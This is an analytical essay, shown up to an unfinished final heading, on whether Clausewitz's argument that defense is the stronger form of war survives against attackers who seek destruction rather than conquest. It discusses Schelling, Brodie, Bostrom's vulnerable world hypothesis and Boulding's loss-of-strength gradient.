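# Does defense keep its advantage against an attacker who wants destruction, not conquest?

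## Why Clausewitz held that defense is the stronger form of war

It usually takes fewer soldiers to hold a position than to capture one. In *On War*, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz developed this rule of thumb into a theory. Much of the theory depends on the attacker's need to advance, feed his army and keep what he wins. How much of it still applies to an attacker who only wants to do damage, with nuclear weapons, pathogens or computer code?

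Clausewitz (1780–1831) joined the Prussian army as a boy, fought revolutionary France on the Rhine, became a prisoner of the French in the war of 1806, and entered Russian service against Napoleon in 1812. From 1818 he directed the war academy in Berlin, which left him time to expand his manuscript. He died before finishing it, and his widow Marie published the papers as she found them. The argument about defense is in Book VI, which he meant to rewrite and described in a late note as "a mere essay". The companion Book VII, on attack, consists of sketches. But in the same note he listed the superiority of defense among the propositions he thought plainly true.

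### Preserving and acquiring

Clausewitz defined defense as warding off a blow, and its distinguishing feature as waiting for that blow. A campaign is defensive if the defender waits for the enemy to enter the theater of war, the region where the defender means to fight. The defender can then shoot, counterattack and strike exposed detachments freely, and Clausewitz thought it absurd to defend without striking back.

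Clausewitz makes his central claim in the opening chapter of Book VI, *Offence and Defence*. A defender wants to keep something and an attacker wants to get it, and "To preserve is easier than to acquire" (J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, since replaced as the standard text). The claim assumes that both sides have equal means. It holds that the same force achieves more in defense than in attack, not that defenders usually win, and an army of 300,000 may well overrun one of 80,000. In modern terms, this is a claim about the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to reach a given goal with those the defender needs to prevent it.

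Clausewitz thought preserving was easier partly because time favors the defender. The attacker has to change something, while the defender already has what he wants if nothing happens. Every pause therefore helps the defender, whether it comes from error, fear or laziness. As Clausewitz put it, "He reaps where he has not sowed." He believed that such pauses saved Prussia more than once in the Seven Years' War, and he compared the defender to the party in a lawsuit who already has possession. The other general reason is that the side that waits gets more use out of hills, rivers and cover.

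Clausewitz considered defense stronger but not always preferable, because a successful defense leaves the defender roughly where he started, whereas a successful attack gains new land and new means of making war. He therefore advised staying on the defensive only for as long as weakness requires it, and attacking as soon as one is strong enough.

Clausewitz gives two short arguments that defense is the stronger form, and the second is better. The first is that if attack were stronger and also offered more to gain, nobody would ever defend. This proves less than he thought, because most defenders were attacked and did not choose their role. The second is that a general with two fronts attacks with his stronger army and defends with his weaker one. Clausewitz had never heard of anyone doing the reverse, even though generals generally prefer to attack. They evidently believe that defending takes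 a smaller force than attacking.

### What decides a campaign

Setting aside numbers and the quality of the troops, Clausewitz thought that three things decide a battle: surprise, ground, and attack from several sides. The attacker gets one big surprise, when his whole army falls on the defender's, but the defender can spring smaller surprises throughout the fight. The ground favors the defender, who knows it and can stay hidden almost until the decisive moment, while the attacker has to advance along visible roads. The attacker can more easily surround the entire opposing army, but the defender can more easily attack separate divisions from several sides once they have committed themselves.

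Clausewitz described how the advantage had shifted between attack and defense. In the Thirty Years' War, armies took so long to form up that the side already in line had a great head start. Troops then learned to maneuver faster, which helped the attacker. Defenders moved behind rivers and onto heights, until attackers learned to cross broken country in separate columns and go around them. Defenders stretched their lines to prevent this, but attackers broke through the thin lines, so defenders began to hold their forces in large concealed masses, ready to move once the attacker's plan was clear. Clausewitz allowed that attackers might yet discover "some new and powerful element". Writing more than a century before the ballistic missile, he thought this unlikely, and he expected terrain to restore the defender's natural superiority in any case.

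For a whole campaign, Clausewitz expands his list to six factors: ground, surprise, attack from several sides, the help of the theater of war (fortresses, depots and everything that goes with them), the support of the people, and the great moral forces (roughly, morale). Ground favors the defender for the same reasons as in battle.

Surprise favors the attacker more in strategy than in battle, since a strategic surprise can end a war at a stroke. But Clausewitz says this happens only if the defender has made some great and uncommon mistake. The attacker can achieve a milder surprise by arriving with superior numbers where the defender is thin. Clausewitz's remedy is for the defender to keep his army together and, if the attacker takes a different road, to march against him a few days later with his whole force. Clausewitz notes that this fails if the undefended road leads to something the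 defender cannot leave exposed for those few days, such as an important supply depot, an unprepared fortress or the capital.

Attacking from several sides loses most of its advantage on the scale of a country, even though the attacker has the initiative and can choose his directions. Guns cannot reach across a theater of war, so there is no crossfire, and the distances make it hard to block a line of retreat. The defender in the middle also has shorter roads between his forces, which soldiers call interior lines. Envelopment still threatens supply routes, but that threat matters little at the outset and a great deal later on. By then the invader is the one with long, exposed supply routes, so the defender benefits.

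The defender stays connected to the fortresses and depots that support him, while the attacker leaves his own farther behind with every march. The inhabitants mostly help the defender too. They supply his army with food and transport because they are used to obeying the state, while an invader has to send troops to take both. Clausewitz gave special weight to information, meaning the many small things that local people tell a friendly army more than the reports of paid spies. The most extreme form of popular help was a general rising, like the one in Spain against Napoleon, where the people carried on much of the war themselves.

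Elsewhere in Book VI, Clausewitz counts foreign allies among the defender's resources, because most states have an interest in keeping the existing order. Poland is a difficult case for this claim, since its neighbors divided it up and no other European power fought to stop them. Clausewitz's explanation is that Poland had long ceased to be a state capable of defending itself. This weakens his argument considerably, because it implies that help goes to defenders who are already politically sound. *Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article in the journal *War in History*, makes a more general objection. It argues that Clausewitz's own reasons tend to show that the merits of defense depend largely on the defender's political circumstances, and so he never proves that defense is inherently stronger. That seems right about popular support and allies. It applies much less to terrain, or to the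 distance between an invader and his depots, which is the same whether or not the defending government is popular.

Finally, morale can favor either side. The effects on morale that particularly help an attacker, such as confusion in the enemy's ranks, generally appear after the decisive blow and so do little to bring it about. Clausewitz grants that attacking raises an army's spirits, but he considers this a small factor, soon outweighed by the effect of victory or defeat.

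### How an attack loses strength

Several of the defender's advantages grow as the attacker advances, and Book VII works through the same process from the attacker's side. The short chapter *Decreasing Force of the Attack* names seven causes that drain an attacking army:

1. occupying the enemy's country, which is the object of the attack;
2. guarding the country in the army's rear, to protect its communications and its food;
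3. losses in action and through sickness;
4. distance from supplies and reinforcements;
5. sieges and blockades of fortresses;
6. relaxation of effort;
7. the defection of allies.

An attacker has fewer troops at the front as he advances, because he must leave some behind. Clausewitz reckoned that an attacker who passes a fortress near his supply line must leave a force at least twice as large as its garrison, and half of that garrison may be men who had taken no part in the war until then. The attacker also controls only what he occupies, so he has to station detachments in towns and along the roads. Clausewitz compared a conquering army to a lamp whose oil sinks further and further from the flame.

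An advancing army also makes gains. It destroys enemy troops and stores, takes provinces that would have supplied recruits, lives at the enemy's expense and may scare off his allies. An attacker who grows weaker every day can therefore still win if the defender weakens faster. In *Decreasing Force of the Attack*, Clausewitz calls this rare, but he offers only a few campaigns as examples, not a tally, and the attackers won some of them (the French in Austria and Prussia, the allies in France). In a later chapter he concedes that Napoleon had carried attacks straight through to the enemy's fall. He thinks no campaign between civilized nations had done so before Napoleon, so "rare" was a judgment about ordinary European wars.

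Clausewitz derives his best-known idea about attack, the culminating point, from the attacker's steady loss of strength. *Culminating Point of the Attack* explains that an attacker loses troops to gain advantages that will help him in the peace negotiations. He achieves his object if he is still superior when peace comes, however much his superiority has shrunk. Most attacks reach the culminating point before then, when the attacker can no longer beat the defender and has just enough troops left to defend himself and wait. If he keeps advancing, the advantage shifts to the defender, whose reaction is usually much more violent than the original attack.

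Attackers overshoot the culminating point because it is hard to see. To find it, they have to weigh troops, supplies, morale and politics on both sides, and Clausewitz wrote that "often all hangs on the silken thread of imagination." An attacker who wants territory also has a motive to keep going, because each march gains him more of it while his superiority lasts.

Clausewitz noticed that the vulnerability of an exhausted attacker seems to conflict with his main thesis. If defense is the stronger form of war, the attacker should be safe once he stops and digs in. Clausewitz answers that such a defense lacks most of what makes defense strong. The invader can still use the ground, but he has no prepared theater of war around him, the people are now against him, and waiting helps him less because an enemy who has just lost a province is unlikely to leave him in peace.

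The war in Ukraine gives Clausewitz more mixed support than Jacob Bright (2025) allows in *Theory to Reality*. Bright argues that Russia's invasion of February 2022 ran past its culminating point. Russian supply lines failed near Chornobyl, Ukrainian engineers used a dam to widen the Irpin River into a barrier west of Kyiv, and Russian forces had to give up their advance on the capital. Later the Russians dug in on occupied land, with trenches, anti-vehicle ditches and forward depots, and held off the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. Bright counts both episodes as confirmation. The second does support the claim that defense is stronger, but it fits badly with Clausewitz's explanation, because he expected troops holding conquered ground after a stalled offensive to be weak defenders. The two sides' means were also unequal. By September 2023 forty-seven countries had sent Ukraine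 aid, including 76 billion dollars from the United States alone. Clausewitz would have listed such allies among a defender's natural resources, but their help makes it difficult to say how much Ukraine gained from being on the defensive.

### Ruin by the sword and ruin by exhaustion

The example that Clausewitz leaned on most was Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, which he had watched from the Russian side. In the eighth chapter of Book VI he takes the French center by itself. It began with 300,000 men, and about 90,000 reached Moscow. Napoleon had detached no more than 13,000 for other tasks. That leaves a loss of 197,000, and Clausewitz was certain that battles accounted for less than a third of it. On his figures, then, more than 130,000 men, over two in five of those who set out, fell away through hunger, sickness, exhaustion and the other costs of the march. (His totals for the whole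 invading army are larger: 500,000 crossed the Niemen, and 120,000 fought at Borodino.)

Clausewitz puts the Russian force that faced the French center on the frontier at 80,000. Some senior officers at the Russian headquarters wanted to fight there, so that no enemy should set foot on Russian soil unpunished, though they would have been outnumbered nearly four to one. By Moscow the French center had shrunk to roughly the size of the army it had come to destroy, though the Russian army had also changed by then. These figures are round, and Clausewitz does not say where he got them. A more serious reservation is that, as he admits, no European country except Sweden was placed like Russia, though he maintains that the same principle works everywhere else to a lesser degree.

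Cases like this led Clausewitz to distinguish two ways an attack can fail. The defender may defeat the attacker in battle, or the attacker may be ruined "by his own efforts". At Hohenfriedberg in 1745, Frederick the Great won by fighting alone, striking the Austrians just as they came down from the Silesian mountains, before marching or detachments could have weakened them. At Torres Vedras, in Portugal, Wellington stayed in a fortified camp until hunger and bad weather forced Masséna's French army to retreat. The campaign of 1812 had enough bloody fighting to settle an ordinary war, but Clausewitz knew hardly any other in which the invader so plainly wore himself out.

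How far the defender lets the enemy advance determines how he can hope to ruin him. He can attack as soon as the enemy crosses the border, wait in a position nearby and attack when the enemy appears, hold that position until the enemy storms it, or withdraw into the heart of the country. The longer he waits, the weaker the attacker is when the decision comes, but the more land the defender has given up. Clausewitz likens him to a man who borrows because he is too poor for his circumstances. Near the frontier, a stalemate is a success for the defender. Once he has retreated inland it no longer is, because the enemy may already hold everything he came for and will have to be driven out.

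The two kinds of ruin are connected, as Clausewitz himself says. Exhaustion defeats an attacker when some force is ready to take advantage of it. A starving invader turns back because an army blocks his way; without that army, he could soon feed himself. Even at Torres Vedras, where the British did not weaken the French by fighting, hunger could do so only because Wellington's position kept them from advancing.

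Clausewitz also warned that counting failed invasions may somewhat overstate the strength of defense. Many attacks stopped without a serious fight, and the generals afterward blamed rivers, mountains and uncooperative allies. He suspected that the governments behind these attacks had only half wanted the war, and that a mere show of resistance was enough to halt them.

### What the attacker is after

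In Book VI, chapter 7, Clausewitz writes that the attacker's real object is "the *taking possession of something*". The attacker would be glad to take it without a fight and brings an army in case he needs one. War starts only when the defender resists, so Clausewitz concludes that the defender, in the philosophical sense, begins it. For the same reason, he remarks that a conqueror "is always a lover of peace". In chapter 8 he specifies that the aggressor wants the defender's theater of war, or at least an important part of it, and that a strip a few miles wide will not normally be enough.

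The later chapters build on this. *Culminating Point of the Attack* argues that an attacker has to keep advancing because he aims to possess the enemy's territory, and that occupying this territory is the first of the seven drains on his strength. Book I mentions in passing that an army may invade merely to devastate, but Clausewitz's case for defense concerns attackers who want to conquer.

Conquest, an attack meant to take and keep territory or other assets, is only one use of force. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasts it with the power to hurt. A conqueror must deal with the enemy's strength but can ignore what the enemy wants. A better-armed defender offsets more of the conqueror's strength, leaving him with less to use. In contrast, a victim's ability to retaliate may make an attacker unwilling to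 inflict pain, but it does little to reduce the harm he can do.

Coercion uses that power to change somebody's mind. The coercer threatens damage, or inflicts some and threatens more, so that the victim will hand something over or stop doing something. This works only if the victim understands the demand, still has something to lose, and believes that giving in will end the pain. The coercer does best when he never has to carry out the threat. Schelling cites the American capture of Mexico City in 1847, after which the United States traded the capital back for everything it wanted from the war.

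A destructive attacker wants to do damage, not to hold anything afterward or to bargain. Schelling says little about this kind of attack because inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, and, apart from sport or revenge, he could see no purpose in it except to influence behavior. He does describe a limiting case in which each side delights in the other's pain, so they have nothing to negotiate and would simply go on hurting each other. He classes extermination as brute force, along with seizing and holding, because it requires no cooperation from the victim. But seizure and extermination differ in a way that matters for a theory of defense. An attacker who seizes a province wants it to be worth having afterward and must be there to hold it, while one who only wants its people dead can leave after killing them or attack without ever entering the province.

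An attacker's aim cannot be inferred from the weapons he uses. Schelling points out that the German offensive at Verdun might have been meant to remove French infantry as a military obstacle or to make the deaths of so many sons and husbands unbearable to France, and that the killing would have looked much the same either way. Nuclear weapons increased how far a country's ability to destroy could exceed its ability to seize territory. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted the Soviet Union might destroy people and buildings in Hawaii, New York and Chicago, even though nobody believed it could capture them.

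## The view that the advantages disappear when nothing has to be held

One view of what remains of Clausewitz's argument is that defense was stronger because conquest is hard, so an attacker with no interest in conquest avoids that difficulty. For example, if the Soviet Union could destroy Chicago but not capture it, then the difficulty of capturing cities did nothing to protect Chicago.

### Destroying, creating, preserving

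Schelling opened *Arms and Influence* with the maxim that "it is easier to destroy than to create," which sounds like the reverse of Clausewitz's. The Isegoria blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reprints the original preface, where the line appears. Schelling pointed out that any delinquent who can afford matches can burn down in an hour a house that took several man-years to build. Poisoning dogs is cheaper than raising them. Twenty billion dollars of nuclear arms can destroy more than twenty billion dollars of foreign investment can create.

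In their maxims, Clausewitz compared preserving with acquiring, and Schelling compared destroying with creating. A potential victim needs to know how hard it is to preserve something compared with destroying it. Most houses take little effort to protect from fire, however long they took to build, because a fire brigade helps and few neighbors want to burn them down. Schelling's examples do show that an easy attack can ruin something that was hard to build, but showing that protection fails also requires an argument about defense.

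### Hurting people without beating their army

Schelling argues that until 1945 an army protected the people behind it mainly by standing in the way, so military victory was "the price of admission" for hurting them. The Germans could not bayonet French civilians by the million in the First World War because they had not broken the Allied lines. A shallow advance did little harm to the population, and a deep one usually wrecked the defending army and ended the military phase of the war. An attacker who only wanted to hurt people therefore had to do most of what a conqueror does and faced the same obstacles.

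Attackers usually had to win a war before they could do great damage, but not when the victim was weak. In 1868 General Sheridan planned a campaign against the winter camps of the Plains Indians, who could not move their herds and villages in that season, and in the 1920s and 1930s British aircraft bombed Arabian tribes into submission. Between roughly equal powers, the attacker still had to win first, partly because the available weapons were not good enough. Germany's V-2 rocket flew over every army in its path, but it carried only about a ton of explosive.

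Nuclear weapons made the flight worthwhile. Schelling argued that they changed the order and speed of events, so that a country can now devastate its enemy before winning, or while losing. He did not think the possible number of dead was new. Japan was defenseless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could have exterminated its population without atomic bombs, given enough time and persistence. In a footnote, Schelling recalls the Athenian tyrant Hippias, who gave up a strong position on the Acropolis because his besiegers had caught the defenders' children. An attacker with long-range weapons can threaten the defenders' children without catching them first.

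Speed mattered to Schelling because it leaves no time for reflection or bargaining. It matters at least as much for Clausewitz's theory, because hunger, sickness, flagging effort and allies' second thoughts take weeks or months to weaken an attacker, too long to matter in a war that lasts a few hours.

But destruction can be slow. Schelling asks readers to imagine that only one bomb could fall per day, and thinks the result would resemble guerrilla terror on a massive scale. If an attacker needed months to do his damage, defense would regain some of the advantages that take time to have an effect.

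### Brodie on why no defense was good enough

Schelling mostly took it for granted that the weapons would get through. Bernard Brodie had argued the point twenty years earlier in the first chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). He estimated that one to ten bombs of the existing type could effectively destroy any city in the world. He thought that no adequate defense existed and that the chance of one in the future was "exceedingly remote."

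Brodie reasons that a defense against missiles both reduces the number that arrive and absorbs those that do. London managed both against the V-1 flying bomb in 1944. Towards the end of the main attack, fighters, guns and balloons were bringing down about three-quarters of the bombs. Some 2,300 hit the city in eighty days, but it kept working. On the best day, August 28, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England, and four reached London. Brodie remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the record good. A city cannot absorb atomic bombs, so the defense has to stop practically all of them.

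He then considered the attacker's losses and range. An ordinary bombing campaign used the same planes repeatedly, so it was worthwhile only if roughly 90 percent of them came back from each raid. They also had to carry fuel for the return flight and a heavy load of bombs. A plane that could fly 6,000 miles nonstop might therefore have an effective bombing range of less than 1,500. With an atomic bomb, a single flight does enough damage to justify losing the plane and its crew, so the flight can be one-way. In November 1945 a B-29 stripped of its combat equipment flew almost 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington.

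An attacker who accepts heavy losses is hard to keep out even when he is weaker. Off Okinawa the Japanese lost more than 4,000 planes in two months, but they sank or damaged 253 American warships. Brodie similarly imagined a country that had 5,000 atomic bombs and needed 500 to land on its enemy's cities, so it could lose nine out of every ten and still succeed. He expected the price of a bomb to fall to around a million dollars, less than the price of two B-17 bombers, though each might do a billion dollars of damage.

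This makes the culminating point much less important. Clausewitz's attacker had to stay superior until the peace negotiations, with enough men left to hold what he had won, while Brodie's needs only enough strength to reach the target and may have none left afterward. Distance protects a country much better from conquest than from destruction, and Brodie still thought it would "loom large" for anyone who meant to follow up the bombs with invasion and occupation.

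In *Implications for Military Policy*, the book's second chapter, Brodie (1946) points out that calling the bomb a weapon for aggressors assumes that the aggressor need not fear retaliation. He did not conclude that the attacker would simply win, since fear of retaliation might deter him from attacking. But that fear gives the defender no better means of stopping him if he does attack.

### Clausewitz's advantages one by one

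Neither Brodie nor Schelling went through Clausewitz's lists. The table below applies them to an attacker who strikes from a distance with weapons he already has and wants nothing afterward. The first seven rows are the causes of weakness in *Decreasing Force of the Attack*, and the other six are the factors from Book VI that decide a campaign.

| Clausewitz's item | Against a destructive attacker | Why |
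|---|---|---|
| Occupying the country | Gone | He wants none of it |
| Guarding the rear | Gone | He has no army abroad to feed |
| Losses and sickness | Changed | Losses matter only until the weapons arrive |
| Distance from depots | Changed | He needs range, not a steady flow of supplies |
| Sieges of fortresses | Gone | He can ignore fortresses |
| Relaxation of effort | Remains | It takes a long campaign to matter |
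| Defection of allies | Remains | It also takes time, and he may need no allies |
| Ground | Changed | It can still shelter and hide people, but seldom bars the way |
| Surprise | Changed | The defender may have no time to recover from it |
| Attack from several sides | Changed | He can hit many places at once and exposes no supply route |
| Help of the theater of war | Changed | Fortresses do not delay him, though stores help survivors |
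| Support of the people | Changed | They have no occupier to resist, but can help with warning and repair |
| Morale | Remains | It can favor either side, as before |

Only three of the thirteen advantages disappear outright, and they were not always the most important. In 1812, hunger, sickness and exhaustion, which belong to the third and fourth rows, did far more harm to the French center than detachments did. They came from moving a huge number of men and horses across Russia. An attacker who sends only weapons avoids nearly all of these problems, though he still risks interception on the way.

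Surprise changes the most. Clausewitz's defender could recover from most surprises by marching after the invader a few days later. He also expected to see the attack coming. An invasion needs large stocks of food and equipment, Clausewitz wrote, and while the attacker collects them the defender has time to get ready, usually with less work to do. A country with missiles standing ready gives much less warning, and there is no point in marching after an explosion. (Building the missiles took years, of course, and that is harder to hide.)

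The three remaining rows help the defender less than they seem to. An attacker's allies can desert him only if he has some, and the attack must last long enough for them to leave or for his own side to tire.

Most of the listed advantages survive in some form, so it is too strong to say that they disappear. But the ones that used to ruin invaders worked by making the attacker travel, stay and wait, and a quick attack from a distance requires none of this.

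### Land on loan

Clausewitz could recommend retreat because a defender can win back lost ground. He writes in *Defence of a Theatre of War* that while the defending army is still in the field, it hardly matters how much of the country the enemy has overrun, "for it is only lent to him until the decision." A defender can therefore give up provinces to weaken the enemy, as the Russians did, and retake them later.

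The defender cannot make that trade with lives. If the attacker came to kill, destroying him a month later brings nobody back. Waiting still suits the defender before an attack, because he keeps everything he has, but it is the worst thing he can do once the attack is under way. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it doesn't depend on any particular weapon. It applies to an epidemic that spreads over months as well as to a missile that arrives in half an hour.

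Clausewitz thought of a defender's losses as a loan only when both sides expect the war to end in a real decision. In the halfhearted wars that he thought more common, holding territory becomes an aim in itself, and the defender tries to cover all of it directly. So he already knew of wars in which a defender could not treat each loss as temporary.

The argument's other limit is that conquest can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of Russians during Napoleon's 1812 invasion, while an attacker who only destroys may destroy things that people can replace. Factories, bridges and computer records can be rebuilt if enough people who know how survive. The argument is strongest when the target is human life. It is much weaker when the damage is expensive but reparable, because a resilient enough society can then give up a good deal and get it back, much as Clausewitz's defender gave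 up ground.

### When every point has value

Clausewitz's defender can also leave most of his country unguarded. He keeps his army together in a well-chosen place and relies on the attacker either to come to him or to be at a disadvantage for marching past. An attacker who marches past wants to press on toward his goal but must always be ready to turn and fight. Clausewitz thought there could hardly be "a more disagreeable position strategically", and advised the defender to strike the passing column in the flank.

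In *The Relations of the Offensive and Defensive to Each Other in Tactics*, Clausewitz describes generals of an earlier generation who stretched their armies out between two supports. The ground they occupied had "a direct value at every point", so they had to defend it everywhere, and a single break could undo them. He considers this the exact reverse of good defense. In a later chapter of Book VI, he calls fortified lines "the worst kind of cordon war." He argues that a ditch and a rampart will not hold up thousands of men unless troops are firing from behind them. An army can cover only a short stretch with its fire, so the enemy goes around the line if it is short and breaks through if it is long, while the defending troops are stuck where they are.

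Anyone who wants to protect a population has to do something very similar. People live all over the country, and each town has direct value to its residents. Clausewitz made an exception for undefended roads to the capital or a vital depot, but if the enemy wants to kill people, nearly every road leads to a target of that importance. A missile also has no flank that the defender can strike as it passes.

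Brodie considered an attack by 3,000 bombers, each carrying an atomic bomb and flying separately, on most of the 92 American cities with at least 100,000 people. The 9,000 fighters ready to meet them outnumber the bombers three to one, but fighters over Boston cannot protect Denver. Brodie found it all too easy to imagine that few of the targeted cities would escape.

The attacker's choice of targets is also limited. Those 92 cities held only about 29 percent of the American population, and an attacker with few weapons will want to use them where people and industry are densest, which the defender can work out. Clausewitz made the same point about invasions, arguing that every country has places where an attack gains the most and that a defender who knows nothing of the enemy's plans should prepare there.

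While criticizing fortified lines, he also conceded that they had been of some use against "irregular incursions", meaning raids by people who did not intend to stay, though he thought the troops would have been more useful elsewhere. But an attacker who wants destruction is more like a raider than like Napoleon, and a thin barrier that would not stop a large army may stop a small band. Guarding everything is feasible against weak attackers, though it takes many resources, but it is hopeless against one who can bring overwhelming force to any point.

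### A worn-out method?

Clausewitz's own theory offers a reply, since he expected defense to change its method whenever attackers found a powerful new means. He thought people had always come to despise defense because they had seen one particular method of it become obsolete. Perhaps the bomber and the missile did this to defense by an army on the frontier, and a new method will follow. He was also confident that the ground would always help the defender.

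Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz expressed similar confidence in October 1945, when he said that man had been able to devise a counter-weapon or a defense against every weapon so far. Brodie replied that most of these answers had been partial. After the First World War, the British believed that depth charges and Asdic, their name for sonar, had dealt with the submarine, but slightly improved U-boats sank over 23 million tons of shipping in the Second. People had come to call an answer satisfactory if it only made a weapon less effective, and Brodie thought this "will not do for the atomic bomb." He was surely right about that bomb, but a partial answer may be enough against weapons that do less damage per hit.

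A missile doesn't have to travel along a road the defender can watch, so cover is the only advantage the ground still gives the defender. A Hoover Institution commentary criticizes *The Absolute Weapon* for basing a whole doctrine on two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and argues that a bomb of the same size may do little damage to a hardened target. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the bomb can destroy everything, but it weakens Brodie's argument less, because his argument was mainly about cities. Brodie thought warships at sea would make poor targets because they can scatter and keep moving, but he added that a nation that had lost its larger cities might have little use for a fleet. Digging in, hiding and dispersing protect soldiers and weapons far better than the cities those soldiers are there to defend.

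### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Brodie and Schelling wrote about a handful of governments. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the view its modern form by asking what would happen if many people could do this kind of damage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, and none has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition."

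That condition has three parts. States have only limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has only limited ability to govern itself, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

Of Bostrom's types of vulnerability, "easy nukes" bears most directly on Clausewitz. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities, but that was luck nobody could have counted on beforehand. A technology belongs to this type if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Clausewitz's theory barely applies to attackers in the apocalyptic residual, because they have no army that could dwindle and do not care what happens to them afterward.

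One objection is that hardly anyone wants destruction without conquest. Schelling thought that, apart from sport and revenge, the only purpose of inflicting suffering is to influence somebody's behavior, and an attacker can't coerce people who are dead. Bostrom answers that people vary so much that for any action, however self-defeating, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action."

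The risk depends heavily on how many people have the means of destruction. Suppose a million people have them, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year. The probability that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With ten million people, it is more than 99.99 percent. Making the means easier to get can therefore be as dangerous as making people more violent.

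The main objection to this view is a lack of evidence. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that any of guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes let smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, though warnings of such a trend are common. He also suspected that unlikely catastrophes are a bad guide to reasoning about future policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases are a bad guide to changing the law.

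The reply is that Bostrom's claim concerns some future level of technology, and Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom does not say the world is already vulnerable. A flat trend also doesn't rule out a sudden jump. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from figures on the power of explosives up to 1944, yet Brodie estimated that it was several million times as powerful, pound for pound, as anything before it. This is a good reply, but it is hard to rely on, because if no trend can count against the hypothesis, it is hard to say what would, or when anyone should start to worry. The reply also doesn't address Hanson's point about policy.

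Bostrom's argument is also hard to use against Clausewitz because his definition of "easy nukes" already assumes that devastation is extremely likely. A cheap and terrible weapon would not count if people could usually block it, or could contain and repair its damage. Bostrom describes what would follow if destruction became both cheap and very hard to stop. Whether a given pathogen or piece of code fits that description depends on how well the defenses against it work.

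## The view that a destructive attacker still runs out of strength

A destructive attacker still has to get his weapons to the target, even though he does not have to hold it. If one strike does too little damage, he has to keep striking while the defender shoots at him and makes repairs. He can wear himself out much as an invader does, and the defender may only need to outlast him.

In the second chapter of Book I, Clausewitz includes invading to devastate in a list of ways to make a war more draining for the enemy. The immediate object is "merely to do him damage." He recommends a related method, striking wherever it hurts the enemy most, when defeating the enemy is impossible.

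The attacker Clausewitz describes, who invades to destroy rather than to conquer, still has to march his army into the country. He needs no garrisons, but hunger, sickness and distance weaken his army as they would a conqueror's, and the defending army may confront it on the way.

The same chapter explains how a weaker side can outlast a stronger one. A government makes peace once a war takes more effort than its aim is worth. Frederick the Great never had the strength to overthrow Austria, but over seven years he showed the powers allied against him that the war would take far more effort than they had expected. A state that devastates its neighbor to win concessions may give up for the same reason. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would keep fighting whatever their losses, so a defender can only hope that they actually run out of men or weapons.

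### Raiders

The military historian Archer Jones (2001), in *The Art of War in the Western World*, distinguishes persisting strategies, in which an army takes ground and stays there, from raiding strategies, in which it does damage and leaves. Jones finds that many of the advantages defenders have over invaders do not work against raiders. Raiders can avoid fortified places and attack weakly guarded ones, and a defending army that moves no faster than they do has trouble catching them as they retreat.

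*War Without Pain, and Other Models*, Schelling's (1963) review of a book on conflict, takes an example from the historian Charles Oman. Viking crews surprised scattered farmers, took their animals to move faster on land, and left before a superior force could gather. Once the Vikings had settled in the Danelaw, the part of England under Danish control, they had towns and fields that the English could burn. The example fits Clausewitz's theory well, because the Vikings became vulnerable when they began to hold territory. But it counts against the idea that destructive attackers exhaust themselves, since the Vikings were safest while they only raided.

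Raiders keep this safety only by doing limited damage. A few shiploads of men can burn only so many villages before the local army arrives. To ruin a kingdom they have to come back year after year, and every voyage exposes them to storms, ambushes and an enemy who has had time to prepare.

### How strength falls with distance

*Conflict and Defense* (1962), the book by the economist Kenneth Boulding that Schelling was reviewing, contains a simple model of why distance weakens an attacker, which Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains it with Boulding's diagram of two countries at different points on a line. Each country is strongest at home and loses strength steadily as its forces travel.

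Suppose country A has 100 units of strength at home and country B has 60. Their capitals are 1,000 kilometers apart, and each country loses 5 units for every 100 kilometers from its capital. At a point x kilometers from A's capital, A can bring 100 − 0.05x units and B can bring 60 − 0.05(1,000 − x). The two are equal at x = 900, so A is stronger along nine-tenths of the line, but at B's capital it has only 50 units against B's 60. If A adds 20 units at home, it arrives with 70 and B is no longer safe anywhere. If better transport halves A's losses instead, A arrives with 75.

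A forward base has a similar effect, since the journey starts closer to the target. According to Demarest and colleagues, Boulding concluded that the United States would gain more from stationing forces in Europe than from increasing its total power. As an example of what distance costs, they say an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan, might have cost taxpayers about $130, while a Taliban fighter's might have cost $10. The example comes from a conversation in their office, and they have no written source for it.

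A missile needs no resupply on the way to its target, so within its range the gradient is almost flat. A warhead that arrives explodes with the same force after 5,000 kilometers as after 500. Beyond that range, the missile's strength is zero. Boulding himself wrote in 1964 that transport had become much cheaper and that the range of deadly projectiles had increased enormously.

The example also shows a difference between conquest and destruction that does not depend on missiles. A conqueror who arrives with 50 units and meets 60 has failed. An attacker who only wants to do damage does not need to be the stronger side at the target, so he may be able to use much of his 50 units on the city before the 60 stop him. Distance has helped the defender by halving the damage the attacker can do, but he can still do harm.

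Schelling made a different objection, that the rival powers in Boulding's model settle at a stable frontier where their strengths are equal, whereas Clausewitz expected an attacker who had gone too far to suffer a reversal. That danger also disappears if the attacker sends only missiles, because they have no retreat for the defender to cut off.

### Bombers over Germany

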